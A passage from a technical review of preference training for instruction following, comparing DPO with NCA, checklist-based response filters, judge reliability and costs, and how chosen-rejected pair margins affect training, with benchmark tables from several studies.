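| Round 3 with NCA instead | 58.2 | 58.1 | 26.6 | 49.5 |

Round 3 of DPO raised the IFEval score but lowered LiveBench by 1.5 points and Multi-IF very slightly. An and colleagues attribute the declines to the rewards. In DPO, the reward of a response is its shift from the reference model times $\beta$, or $r(y) = \beta\,h(y)$. During round 3, the rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell below zero. The reference model was the model from round 2, so round 3 had made even the chosen responses less probable.

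### Why both responses became less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. Developers want these rewards to move from 0 and 0 to +1 and −1, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.127. Moving them to −1 and −3 lowers the loss by the same amount.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why training may favour lowering the rejected response's probability. The loss uses logarithms, which are steeper at small values. Lowering a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 changes the loss as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8. As the rejected response becomes less probable, tiny further reductions have a large effect and can dominate training. If both responses lose probability, responses outside the data must gain it.

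DPO is meant to keep the model close to the reference model across all possible responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss also results from a weaker problem, which restrains the model only on responses in the training data. If some response outside the data would earn at least as high a reward, every optimal solution to this weaker problem reduces the probability of the responses in the data to at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of their reference probability.

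This doesn't explain why the trouble appeared in round 3. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute such trouble to pairs whose two responses are very similar. Later rounds might contain more such pairs, because two responses to an instruction with many constraints can agree on all but one. An and colleagues did not test this.

### Correcting it with the NCA loss

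For the last round, An and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with noise contrastive alignment (NCA), a method that Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, had developed to deal with falling probabilities. For pairs, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-r(y_c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(-r(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

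The term $\log\sigma(r(y_c))$ raises the chosen response's reward. The other two terms, each with half the weight, lower the rewards of both responses. For the chosen response, these effects balance at a positive reward of log 2, or about 0.69. No term raises the rejected response's reward.

Because each reward has its own terms, the loss distinguishes the two cases that DPO treats alike. It starts at 1.39 when both rewards are 0. Rewards of +1 and −1 lower it to 1.13, while rewards of −1 and −3 raise it to 1.49.

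In An and colleagues' experiment, NCA stabilised training and gave the best score in every column of the table. It scored 3.8 points higher than DPO in the same round on LiveBench and about 1.5 points higher on IFEval. The gains on Multi-IF were about a point or less and could be noise, since each setting has only one score.

Chen and colleagues recommended NCA mainly for mathematics and coding. Across eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics, DPO lowered the average score of a Mixtral-8×7B model from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. They thought DPO might be better suited to tasks such as summarisation and role-playing, because the preferred response in those tasks is only better than the alternative, not a correct answer to copy. Instructions with constraints fall between these two kinds of task, because a response can meet or break a word limit, but there are many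 good ways to write it.

As an alternative to NCA, Yu and colleagues keep DPO and add an SFT loss on the chosen response, which directly raises its probability. Pipano and colleagues propose another loss that reduced the problem in their experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

### What a high pass rate can mean

Besides the survival rates for SFT data, An and colleagues' comparison with AutoIF gives rates for preference pairs:

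| Method | SFT pass rate | DPO pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIF | 20% | 26% |
| An and colleagues | 85% | 60% |

They conclude that their method produces the same amount of data at a third to a fifth of the cost. The ratio of the SFT rates, about 4.3, supports this, but the ratio of the DPO rates is only 2.3. They don't define "pass rate". A preference pair needs both a passing and a failing response, so if both AutoIF figures counted instructions from the same pool, the DPO rate could not be higher than the SFT rate. It is higher, so the columns must count different things or come from different data.

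Dong and colleagues report pass rates of 26% to 34% for AutoIF, depending on which model generates the data. Their figures count samples that passed AutoIF's check for conflicting requests, so they may not be comparable with An and colleagues' figures.

Even a clearly defined pass rate may reflect good responses, easy constraints or a lenient judge. One of An and colleagues' examples adds a focus on nature, food and local culture to a request for things to do in Okinawa. Most travel advice about Okinawa would meet this constraint anyway. Another example adds "Explain it in 5 paragraphs" to a question about the meaning of life. A response is much less likely to meet that constraint by accident.

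Developers could measure this by asking each question about responses to the original instruction, without the constraint that UltraComposer added. If most of those responses already pass, the constraint is easy and the filter has little effect.

A lenient judge is harder to spot from the pass rate alone. Let *t* be the share of responses that truly pass, *f* the rate of false fails among them, and *g* the rate of false passes among the rest. The observed pass rate is then

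$$t(1-f) + (1-t)\,g$$

A judge with no errors would accept 85% of responses if 85% were good. The acceptance rate would be the same if only 70% were good and the judge accepted all of those plus half of the bad ones, but about 18% of the accepted responses would then be bad. People could tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of accepted responses. This would be especially useful for An and colleagues' data, because the same model wrote and judged the responses.

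Developers can also test a judge by planting errors and checking whether its scores fall. *GraphForge* did this with its agent's documents. Deleting a worksheet that a question depended on lowered that question's score by 0.377 on average, while altering rows, numbers or citations lowered it by only 0.013 to 0.022. Scores on unrelated questions changed by 0.016 on average, so these smaller errors had barely any effect on the judge's scores. A high pass rate from this judge would be good evidence that the worksheets exist, but weak evidence that their numbers are right.

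A third test is to train on randomly chosen candidates. *GraphForge* trained one copy of a model on the best-scoring attempts at the 462 tasks that passed its filter, and another copy on random attempts at the same tasks. On Workspace-Bench-Lite, a benchmark of office tasks, the best-scoring attempts raised the model's score by 4.0 points in both software set-ups tested, while random attempts raised it by 1.1 and 2.8. The judge's choices helped, but part of the gain came from training on those tasks at all. On GDPVal, another benchmark of professional work, the differences were too noisy to show whether the judge's choices helped.

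### What judging costs

The total number of scores is the number of instructions multiplied by the candidates per instruction, the questions per candidate and the scores per question. With 130,000 instructions, two candidates per instruction and 25 scores per question, RLCF would need 32.5 million scores if each checklist had five questions. Viswanathan and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and ran it on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

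| Scores per question | Hours on eight GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Training a model on the finished pairs took about three hours on the same kind of machine, so judging with 25 scores took roughly 30 times as long. Going from 3 scores to 25 did not quite triple the judging time, probably because the judge can process a prompt once and then produce several scores for it.

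Using five scores instead of 25 saves more than half the time and keeps much of the benefit. The trained models did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench with any number of scores. But on FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25, and the models did significantly worse on constraints about content and situation. These constraints are often ambiguous, so the judge's scores probably vary more. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so it is about 2.2 times as large with five scores as with 25. RLCF is particularly sensitive to this error because it selects pairs by their largest difference on any question, so one noisy score can be enough to get a pair selected.

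Developers can also make fewer calls to the judge. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes using either a separate call for each question or one call for the whole checklist, and uses the single call. An and colleagues' prompt also handles several questions at once, and they estimate that generating and evaluating the responses ideally takes only three or four model calls. Yu and colleagues repeat the scoring three times and take the median for each question, which protects against noise with less computation than 25 scores.

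Writing the questions also adds running time. *C2* (2026) found that a judge that generates its own checklist, and sometimes has to retry, took 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as a similar judge without one. With Qwen3-8B, that meant 4.8 seconds per example instead of 2.0. Yu and colleagues reduce this overhead by writing their checklists once and reusing them for every candidate and each new model they train.

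## How much does the filter improve the trained model?

To measure how much a filter helps, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on two sets of responses, only one of which was filtered. Both sets would need to be the same size, answer the same instructions and come from the same model. Few experiments come close to this. Most compare complete methods that also differ in their instructions, in the model that wrote the responses or in the amount of data.

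### Training with and without the filter

An and colleagues removed the filter from their method, UltraIF, and ran SFT on all the responses, including those that had failed a question. Performance fell by 3.35 to 5.36 points, and the drop grew as UltraComposer added more constraints. Some growth is expected, because more unfiltered responses will break at least one constraint when an instruction has more of them.

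The description of this experiment gives the loss only as a range, without naming the benchmark or specifying whether the filtered and unfiltered sets were the same size. If An and colleagues just skipped the filtering step, their 85% pass rate implies that the unfiltered set was about 18% larger. Extra data usually helps, so the filter's benefit would then be slightly larger than these figures. The filter also mattered more than the difficulty of the instructions. Training on instructions with three rounds of added constraints, the best setting, gained only 0.73 to 1.66 points.

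Li and colleagues kept the filter and varied the number of candidates it could choose from for each instruction. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 43.61 with one candidate, which left the filter no choice, to 48.81 with the best of twelve. The instructions were the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that choosing by checklist helps. It has two weaknesses. HealthBench also uses a judge and a list of criteria, so it resembles the filter. And in their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the best of six candidates scored only 44.4, barely more than the single-candidate model here, so the two experiments probably differ in their data or in some other setting.

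A filter matters most when a model trains on its own responses, because without one there is almost nothing to learn. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts response *y* and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be the model's chance of writing an acceptable response to instruction *x*. In the first step of SFT, the average direction in which the accepted responses push the parameters is

$$\frac{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,a(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,a(y)} \;=\; \frac{\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,a(y)}{s} \;=\; \nabla_\theta \log s$$

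where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction that raises a quantity fastest. Training on the accepted responses therefore raises the pass rate. Without a filter, $a(y)$ is 1 for every response, *s* is always 1, and the average push is zero. The result assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 and sees the same prompt when it writes and when it trains.

An and colleagues tried this kind of self-training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote the responses, judged them and learned from them. Its scores rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points on IFEval, depending on the amount of data, by 3.7 to 5.4 on Multi-IF and by 2.3 on FollowBench. No stronger model wrote the responses, so the filter is a likely source of the gain. But the prompt may also have contributed. When the model wrote its responses, the prompt included advice to follow the constraints strictly and leave out introductory phrases.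 The training examples contained only the original instruction, without this advice, so the model could learn to behave as if it had received it.

### Checklists against other ways of scoring

The most informative comparison is in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the instructions, the starting model and the training algorithm fixed, and changed what scored the responses. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instructions were real user requests from a collection called WildChat, and the algorithm was DPO. Besides their checklists (RLCF), they tried four other scorers:

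- Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters.
- ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.
- A judge that rates each response from 1 to 5 on four general qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and averages the ratings.
- The same judge with nearly the same prompt as in RLCF, giving 25 overall scores from 0 to 100, but without a checklist.

They also ran ordinary SFT on unfiltered responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, uses a judge to compare a model's responses to general requests with a reference model's responses. The version in the table corrects for judges' preference for longer responses.

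| Training | IFEval, strict prompt-level | IFEval, loose prompt-level | InFoBench | FollowBench, full satisfaction | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the larger model's responses | 64.1 | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
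| DPO, judge with four qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| DPO, judge without checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, checklist (RLCF) | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the questions. Training with the judge alone made the model slightly worse on every benchmark. When the same judge used a checklist, the trained model scored 8 points higher on InFoBench and 5 points higher on FollowBench. Part of that difference comes from the programs that RLCF adds to the judge, but without them the checklist model was still 3.5 points ahead on FollowBench. The checklist also uses more computation, because the judge gives 25 scores for each question instead of 25 for the whole response. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less noisy scores.

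The score of 72.6 for the judge with four qualities is doubtful, because its published results across FollowBench's five difficulty levels average 70.1. At three levels, the results are identical to those for the judge without a checklist, which suggests a copying error. RLCF has the best score on FollowBench with either figure.

Its advantage there was largest on instructions with many constraints. Full satisfaction rose from 87.4% to 88.6% on instructions with one constraint, and from 54.4% to 61.8% on those with five. Among constraint types, the largest gain was on content constraints, which require the model to cover a particular aspect of an open-ended question. The score on these rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach a model to pay attention to the whole instruction.

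The Skywork reward model gave the best results on both benchmarks of general requests, by 0.5 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. These benchmarks measure overall quality, which reward models learn to predict from people's preferences. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Skywork picked the response people prefer 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a checklist. But training with Skywork gave worse results than training with checklists on instructions with constraints, so a scorer's accuracy at predicting people's preferences is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

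Training with Skywork lowered the strict IFEval score by 4.5 points but raised the loose score by 0.8. It seems to have added the kind of formatting or opening line that the loose version ignores. RLCF shows a milder form of the same pattern, with the loose score rising by 2.3 points and the strict score barely changing.

The starting model also matters. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, plain SFT on WildChat conversations produced a higher FollowBench score than RLCF did.

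| Training of the base model | IFEval, strict prompt-level | InFoBench | FollowBench, full satisfaction | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 74.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| SFT on WildChat | 33.5 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 8.8 |
| DPO, checklist (RLCF) | 35.9 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 |

RLCF was ahead on the other benchmarks, although it left Arena-Hard unchanged. SFT probably did better on FollowBench because it used responses from a stronger model, while DPO could only rank the base model's own responses, many of them poor. The programs lowered the base model's scores, and without them RLCF nearly matched SFT. The SFT data wasn't filtered with checklists, so this comparison doesn't show how filtered SFT would have performed.

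### UltraIF as a whole

The published improvements from UltraIF reflect the whole method, so they are larger than the effect of its filter alone. An and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with models trained on other data. The supervisor in the table is the model that wrote and judged the responses.

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, strict prompt-level | IFEval, loose prompt-level | Multi-IF, third turn | InFoBench | FollowBench, partial satisfaction |
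|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT without added constraints, 10,000 examples | 44.0 | 54.3 | 18.5 | 81.6 | 59.6 |
| AutoIF, 10,000 | 47.1 | 56.9 | 20.5 | 80.6 | 60.4 |
| UltraIF SFT, 70B supervisor, 10,000 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 22.3 | 81.9 | 59.5 |
| The same, then DPO on 8,000 pairs | 58.2 | 65.3 | 26.6 | 83.6 | 60.0 |
| UltraIF SFT, 8B supervisor, 10,000 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 28.1 | 77.8 | 55.9 |
| UltraIF SFT, 8B supervisor, 175,000 | 69.9 | 72.5 | 42.2 | 79.2 | 59.9 |
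| The same, then DPO on 20,000 pairs | 71.4 | 75.4 | 46.9 | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 74.9 | 51.3 | 81.3 | 63.4 |

With 10,000 examples each, UltraIF's SFT model scores 6.8 points higher than AutoIF's on the strict IFEval measure. Both methods filter their data, so this gap doesn't show what a filter adds. UltraIF also has different instructions, a wider range of constraints and a different prompt for writing the responses. The prompt may matter a great deal, because it forbids openings such as "Here is the answer". The loose IFEval measure ignores such openings, and there UltraIF's lead shrinks to 1.7 points. On FollowBench, AutoIF is slightly ahead.

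UltraIF's main result is that its trained base model about matches Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta reportedly trained on tens of millions of instruction-following examples. The model from UltraIF's largest run scores higher on IFEval, slightly lower on InFoBench and FollowBench, and 4.4 points lower on the third turn of Multi-IF conversations. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also the supervisor in that run, so the base model learned from its responses and benefited indirectly from much of Meta's training.

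Adding examples helped more than filtering them. Going from 10,000 to 175,000 examples raised the strict IFEval score by 14 points, while An and colleagues lost 3 to 5 points when they removed the filter. The larger set also included conversations with several turns, so size doesn't account for the whole gain. Dong and colleagues found that AutoIF worked better with a stronger supervisor. With GPT-4, it gained over 15% on IFEval's loose prompt-level measure.

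The gains in following instructions did not fully carry over to mathematics and code, as measured by GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF | 51.5 | 46.3 | 9.2 |
| UltraIF SFT | 48.6 | 43.9 | 12.2 |
| UltraIF SFT, then DPO | 48.1 | 47.6 | 16.0 |
| UltraIF, largest run | 68.0 | 55.5 | 31.4 |
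| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.8 | 65.2 | 18.3 |

Even the largest run scores 13 points below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in mathematics and 10 below in programming, although it scores well above it on Arena-Hard. The comparison omits the base model before training, so we can't tell whether UltraIF improved or damaged these skills. Questions about tone, length and topic give a model little practice in solving problems. The model trained on the larger set, which drew on more varied requests, did much better than the one trained on the small set.

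### RubricHub as a whole

Li and colleagues report results for four versions of Qwen3-14B: the base model, and the base model after filtered SFT, after reinforcement learning with checklist scores as the reward, and after both. The table also includes Qwen's own post-trained model, run without extended reasoning. IFBench, like IFEval, uses code to check constraints, but its constraints are less familiar. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

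| Qwen3-14B | IFEval | IFBench | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.5 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 22.8 | 44.9 | 5.2 |
| Filtered SFT | 80.0 | 21.4 | 45.8 | 44.4 | 72.3 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 37.1 | 58.4 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 65.6 |
| Filtered SFT, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 69.3 | 79.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen's own post-trained model | 85.6 | 28.2 | 51.1 | 46.7 | 63.6 | 21.0 |

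Filtered SFT raised IFEval by 30.5 points, but a base model has not yet learned to answer requests, so training on 30,000 responses from GPT-5.1 would teach it a lot even without a filter. The experiment with different numbers of candidates gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. If it used the same 14-billion-parameter base model as Li and colleagues' other analyses, training on one candidate per instruction raised HealthBench from 22.8 to 43.6, and choosing the best of twelve added another 5.2 points. By those figures, about four fifths of the improvement came from learning from GPT-5.1 and one fifth from choosing among more candidates.

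Reinforcement learning produced higher scores than filtered SFT on every benchmark in the table. Starting reinforcement learning from the filtered SFT model instead of the base model added 7.6 points on IFEval and 14.3 on IFBench, but almost nothing on GPQA-Diamond. The comparison with Qwen's own model is uneven because Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately for medicine, writing, science, chat and instruction following. Each score after reinforcement learning comes from a specialized model, while Qwen's scores come from one general model.

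RubricHub does not systematically cover difficult mathematics or competitive programming, so GPQA-Diamond is the nearest test of problem solving. Filtered SFT raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 7 points but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's from 36.2 to 34.7.

### Filters that check answers

Three studies from 2026 used filters that compare a final answer with a known result or run tests, instead of asking verification questions. The results of these checks are far less ambiguous than a judge's answers, so the studies help to show when this kind of training works.

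In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. They first trained both on explanations written by a larger model, Kimi K3. Each model then attempted each of 40,000 training reactions eight times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on attempts that reached the recorded product. Finally, they trained both models with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts.

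| Accuracy on new reactions | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from Kimi K3 | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| After filtered SFT on its own attempts | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| After DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |

Filtered SFT raised the smaller model's score by 7.9 points but didn't measurably improve the larger model. This difference fits the calculation above. Before this stage, 16.6% of the smaller model's attempts at the training reactions were correct, compared with 85.8% of the larger model's. If a single parameter controlled the log-odds of success, the gradient from each accepted attempt would be 1 − *s*, or about 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. The researchers tried to compensate by giving the larger model more examples of reactions that it solved only some of the time, but it still didn't improve.

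The filtered SFT stage also helped prepare the smaller model for DPO. When Aneesh and colleagues skipped it, DPO reached only 37.1%. In a repeated-sampling test, the two stages together raised the model's single-attempt accuracy by about 13 points, but raised the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts by only about 4 points. The model had mostly become more reliable at reactions it could already solve.

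Filtered SFT can also make a model worse. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model ranks 30 short videos for a user, one of which the user is known to have liked or watched at length. A ranking scores $1/\log_2(1+r)$ if the known video is at rank *r* in the top five and 0 otherwise, and the test score is the average over 400 users. After a first round of SFT, the model wrote eight rankings for each training user, and the filter kept the first valid one that put the known video on top, if any did. Training on these rankings lowered the 8B model's test score from 0.237 to 0.211, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.047 to −0.005. The score of a 1.7B model did not change measurably.

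Tang and colleagues did not establish why the score fell, but lucky guesses may have contributed. A random ranking has a 1 in 30 chance of putting the right video first, so with eight attempts, a model that guessed would pass the filter for about 24% of users. The explanations attached to those rankings would be worthless as examples. The strict requirement of first place may be another cause. In reinforcement learning, the 8B model scored 0.232 when rewarded only for first place and 0.277 when it also received partial credit for ranks two to five. Responses can also pass a checklist filter by luck when a vague question is easy to satisfy.

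*SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, tested a filter that selects problems rather than attempts. One model trained on a random sample of correct attempts, and the other trained only on correct attempts at problems that the agent solved some of the time. The second model fixed 57.8% of the test problems, against 54.2% for the first. Problems that the agent always failed have no correct attempts, so the difference comes from leaving out the ones it always solved. As in the chemistry experiment, the model gained little from examples it already handled reliably.

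### Do the benchmarks favour the filter?

InFoBench's judge answers the same kind of yes/no questions as the filters' judges, so a model trained on filtered data might score higher by producing responses that judge models tend to score highly, without following instructions any better. The filters used Llama or Qwen models as judges and InFoBench used GPT-4, so the quirks of a single model can't explain the gains, but biases that many language models share still could.

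The RLCF results give this objection only weak support. Training with the checklist raised InFoBench by 6.0 points, but it raised IFEval, which is scored by code, by only 2.3 points on the loose measure and 0.1 on the strict one. However, training with ArmoRM, a reward model that answers no questions about the instruction, raised InFoBench by 5.4 points, nearly as much as the checklist did, so similarity between the filter and the benchmark is unlikely to explain most of the gain. It's also possible that DPO with any reasonably good scorer produces the kind of response that GPT-4 accepts, in which case InFoBench can't show much about checklists in particular.

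UltraIF's results, by contrast, suggest that the filter did not mainly teach the model to please judges, which should have produced a larger gain on InFoBench than on IFEval. Compared with the model trained on plain ShareGPT data, the UltraIF SFT model scored only 0.3 points higher on InFoBench and about the same on FollowBench. On IFEval it gained 10 points by the strict measure and 4 by the loose one.

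The two kinds of benchmark can rank models differently. With 10,000 SFT examples, the model trained with the 70B supervisor scored 4.1 points higher on InFoBench than the one trained with the 8B supervisor, but 1.8 points lower on IFEval and 5.8 points lower on the third turn of Multi-IF. The larger supervisor probably writes better prose, which can raise the score a judge gives but not the score from a program that counts words.

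RubricHub offers some support for the objection. After filtered SFT, its 14-billion-parameter model did better than Qwen's own on four of six judge-scored benchmarks, including WritingBench and Arena-Hard. It did worse on IFEval, IFBench and GPQA-Diamond, the three benchmarks scored with code or an answer key. Learning from GPT-5.1 could produce this pattern by improving the model's writing or by teaching it a style that judges like, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

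Benchmarks scored by code don't depend on a judge's tastes, but training data can resemble these benchmarks too. IFEval's constraints have been public since 2023, and many training sets now contain similar ones. Li and colleagues took their instruction-following examples from IFTRAIN, a set of constraints that programs can check. Filtered SFT then raised the IFEval score by 30.5 points, but raised the score on IFBench, which has less familiar constraints, by only 5.0.

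## Which pairs, from which instructions, teach the most?

The pairing rules described so far come from different teams with different data, so their results don't show which kind of pair a developer should prefer. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed one property of the pairs at a time and kept the amount of training data fixed within each comparison.

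The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write about 48,000 instructions, each with four, five or six constraints that code can check. One instruction is to write a study guide to the American Revolution that opens with a given sentence, has its eighth sentence in capitals, includes exactly seven parentheses and ends with a one-sentence summary marked "TL;DR". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote 64 responses to each instruction, and a program counted the constraints each response met. They used these counts to pair responses and trained the same 8B model on the pairs with DPO.

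They tested the models on IFEval and on three new sets of about 500 instructions, with four, five and six constraints. The new sets use IFEval's types of constraint, which differ from the 23 types in the training data, so a higher score means the training carried over to unfamiliar constraints. All scores below measure full satisfaction, averaged over 16 responses per instruction.

### Wide and narrow margins

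These results come from training on instructions with four constraints.

| Constraints met, chosen v. rejected | Margin | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.7 | 27.8 | 7.3 |
| 4 v. 1 | 3 | 79.2 | 37.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 v. 2 | 2 | 77.4 | 37.7 | 13.8 |
| 4 v. 3 | 1 | 74.1 | 33.4 | 10.7 |
| 3 v. 0 | 3 | 79.0 | 39.5 | 13.8 |
| 3 v. 1 | 2 | 78.7 | 38.5 | 14.0 |
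| 3 v. 2 | 1 | 74.6 | 33.6 | 11.2 |

Narrowing the margin from three to one lowered the IFEval score by 4 to 5 points. Training on five-constraint instructions gave the same pattern. Pairs of five against two raised the score to 76.3, while pairs of five against four raised it only to 72.4, barely above the score before training.

Since the DPO loss ignores the margin, a wide one must help through what the two responses contain. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the effect of one pair in a simplified model that represents each response by a list of features:

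$$\Delta v = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r)\big]$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in the parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, $\phi(y)$ is the features of response *y*, and *m* is the current gap between the two rewards. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. Features that both responses share cancel out.

Narrow pairs teach less, perhaps because a smaller share of the differences between their two responses concerns the constraints. Two responses to the same instruction usually differ in wording, length and order, whatever their margin. With a margin of three, they also differ on at least three constraints, but with a margin of one, they may differ on only one.

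### Does the chosen response have to be perfect?

At equal margins, it made little difference whether the chosen response met all four constraints or only three. On the four-constraint test, training on imperfect chosen responses gave slightly better results at every margin, and the same was true when the training instructions had five constraints. In parallel experiments with a different sampling method, perfect chosen responses usually gave slightly better results. Kim and colleagues conclude that the margin matters more than absolute correctness, provided the chosen response is reasonably correct. In these comparisons, it always met at least three quarters of the constraints.

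The most surprising result came from pairs in which the chosen response met three constraints and the rejected response met none. Training on these pairs raised the share of responses that met every constraint on the four-constraint test from 27.8% to 39.5%, even though none of the chosen responses met all of their own constraints. Different chosen responses missed different constraints, so the model could still learn each constraint from the responses that met it.

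A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain this. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the probabilities of the response among the chosen and the rejected ones. What counts is how much more common something is among the chosen responses, so it needn't be present in all of them.

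Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the model learns each constraint separately and that every constraint is equally easy to miss. If the chosen response meets three of four constraints and the rejected response meets one, a given constraint holds in 75% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones. Those are odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, so with $\beta$ at 1 the formula multiplies the model's original odds of meeting the constraint by nine. A model that met it 60% of the time would then meet it 93% of the time, well above the 75% in its chosen examples.

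Pan and colleagues nevertheless draw the opposite lesson from their work, arguing that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. In support, their experiments found that changing the quality of the rejected responses had little effect, while better chosen responses consistently helped, even when the gap between chosen and rejected stayed the same. They also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. This can't hold exactly for a neural network, because its parameters affect all responses at once, and the pairs of three against zero are a counterexample.

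The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Pan and colleagues accept that a model learns nothing from DPO when the chosen and rejected responses are very similar, which could explain why a margin of one did badly. It doesn't explain why, with five-constraint instructions, even reducing the margin from three to two lowered IFEval scores by 2 points. The results may differ because "better" means something different in each study. A response of higher overall quality can contain better ideas and writing for the model to learn from, whereas a response that meets a fourth formatting rule adds only that rule. Kim and colleagues' experiment is the closer match for a filter that counts explicit constraints.

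### What this means for the filter

A filter that accepts only perfect chosen responses discards every instruction whose best candidate misses a constraint. This makes sense for SFT, because the model would imitate the violation. In DPO, the violation matters less if the rejected response shares it. In the Shakespeare example, candidates B and D are both in plain modern English, so pairing them teaches the model to list ten books but little about tone. A over D would still be the better pair because its margin is two.

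The results therefore favour requiring a wide margin and a nearly perfect chosen response over requiring a perfect chosen response and accepting any margin. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses a similar rule for helpfulness data, accepting an imperfect chosen response if the rejected one scores clearly lower. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, justifies such rules on the grounds that a large difference between the two responses shows the model what to avoid even when the chosen one has flaws.

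However, when pairs are chosen by counting constraints, the rejected response may meet a constraint that the chosen one misses, and DPO would then push the model away from that constraint. If the chosen response meets three of four constraints and the rejected one meets two, this would happen in half of such pairs if every combination were equally likely. It can't happen when the chosen response meets every constraint. Yet pairs of three against two did about as well as pairs of four against three, so these conflicts were either rare or fairly harmless. They may have been rare because both responses tend to miss the hardest constraint. Developers can remove the risk with the Pareto rule, which excludes such pairs.

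### Mixed margins and shared openings

Kim and colleagues also replaced some of the wide-margin pairs with narrower ones while keeping the total number fixed. With four-constraint instructions, training on pairs of four against one gave an IFEval score of 78.5, and training on a mixture of margins from three down to one gave 80.0. With five-constraint instructions, the corresponding mixture lowered the IFEval score from 78.9 to 78.5 but raised the six-constraint score from 14.6 to 15.3. The results are somewhat mixed, as the body of the paper says, although the abstract says that mixtures "often" do best.

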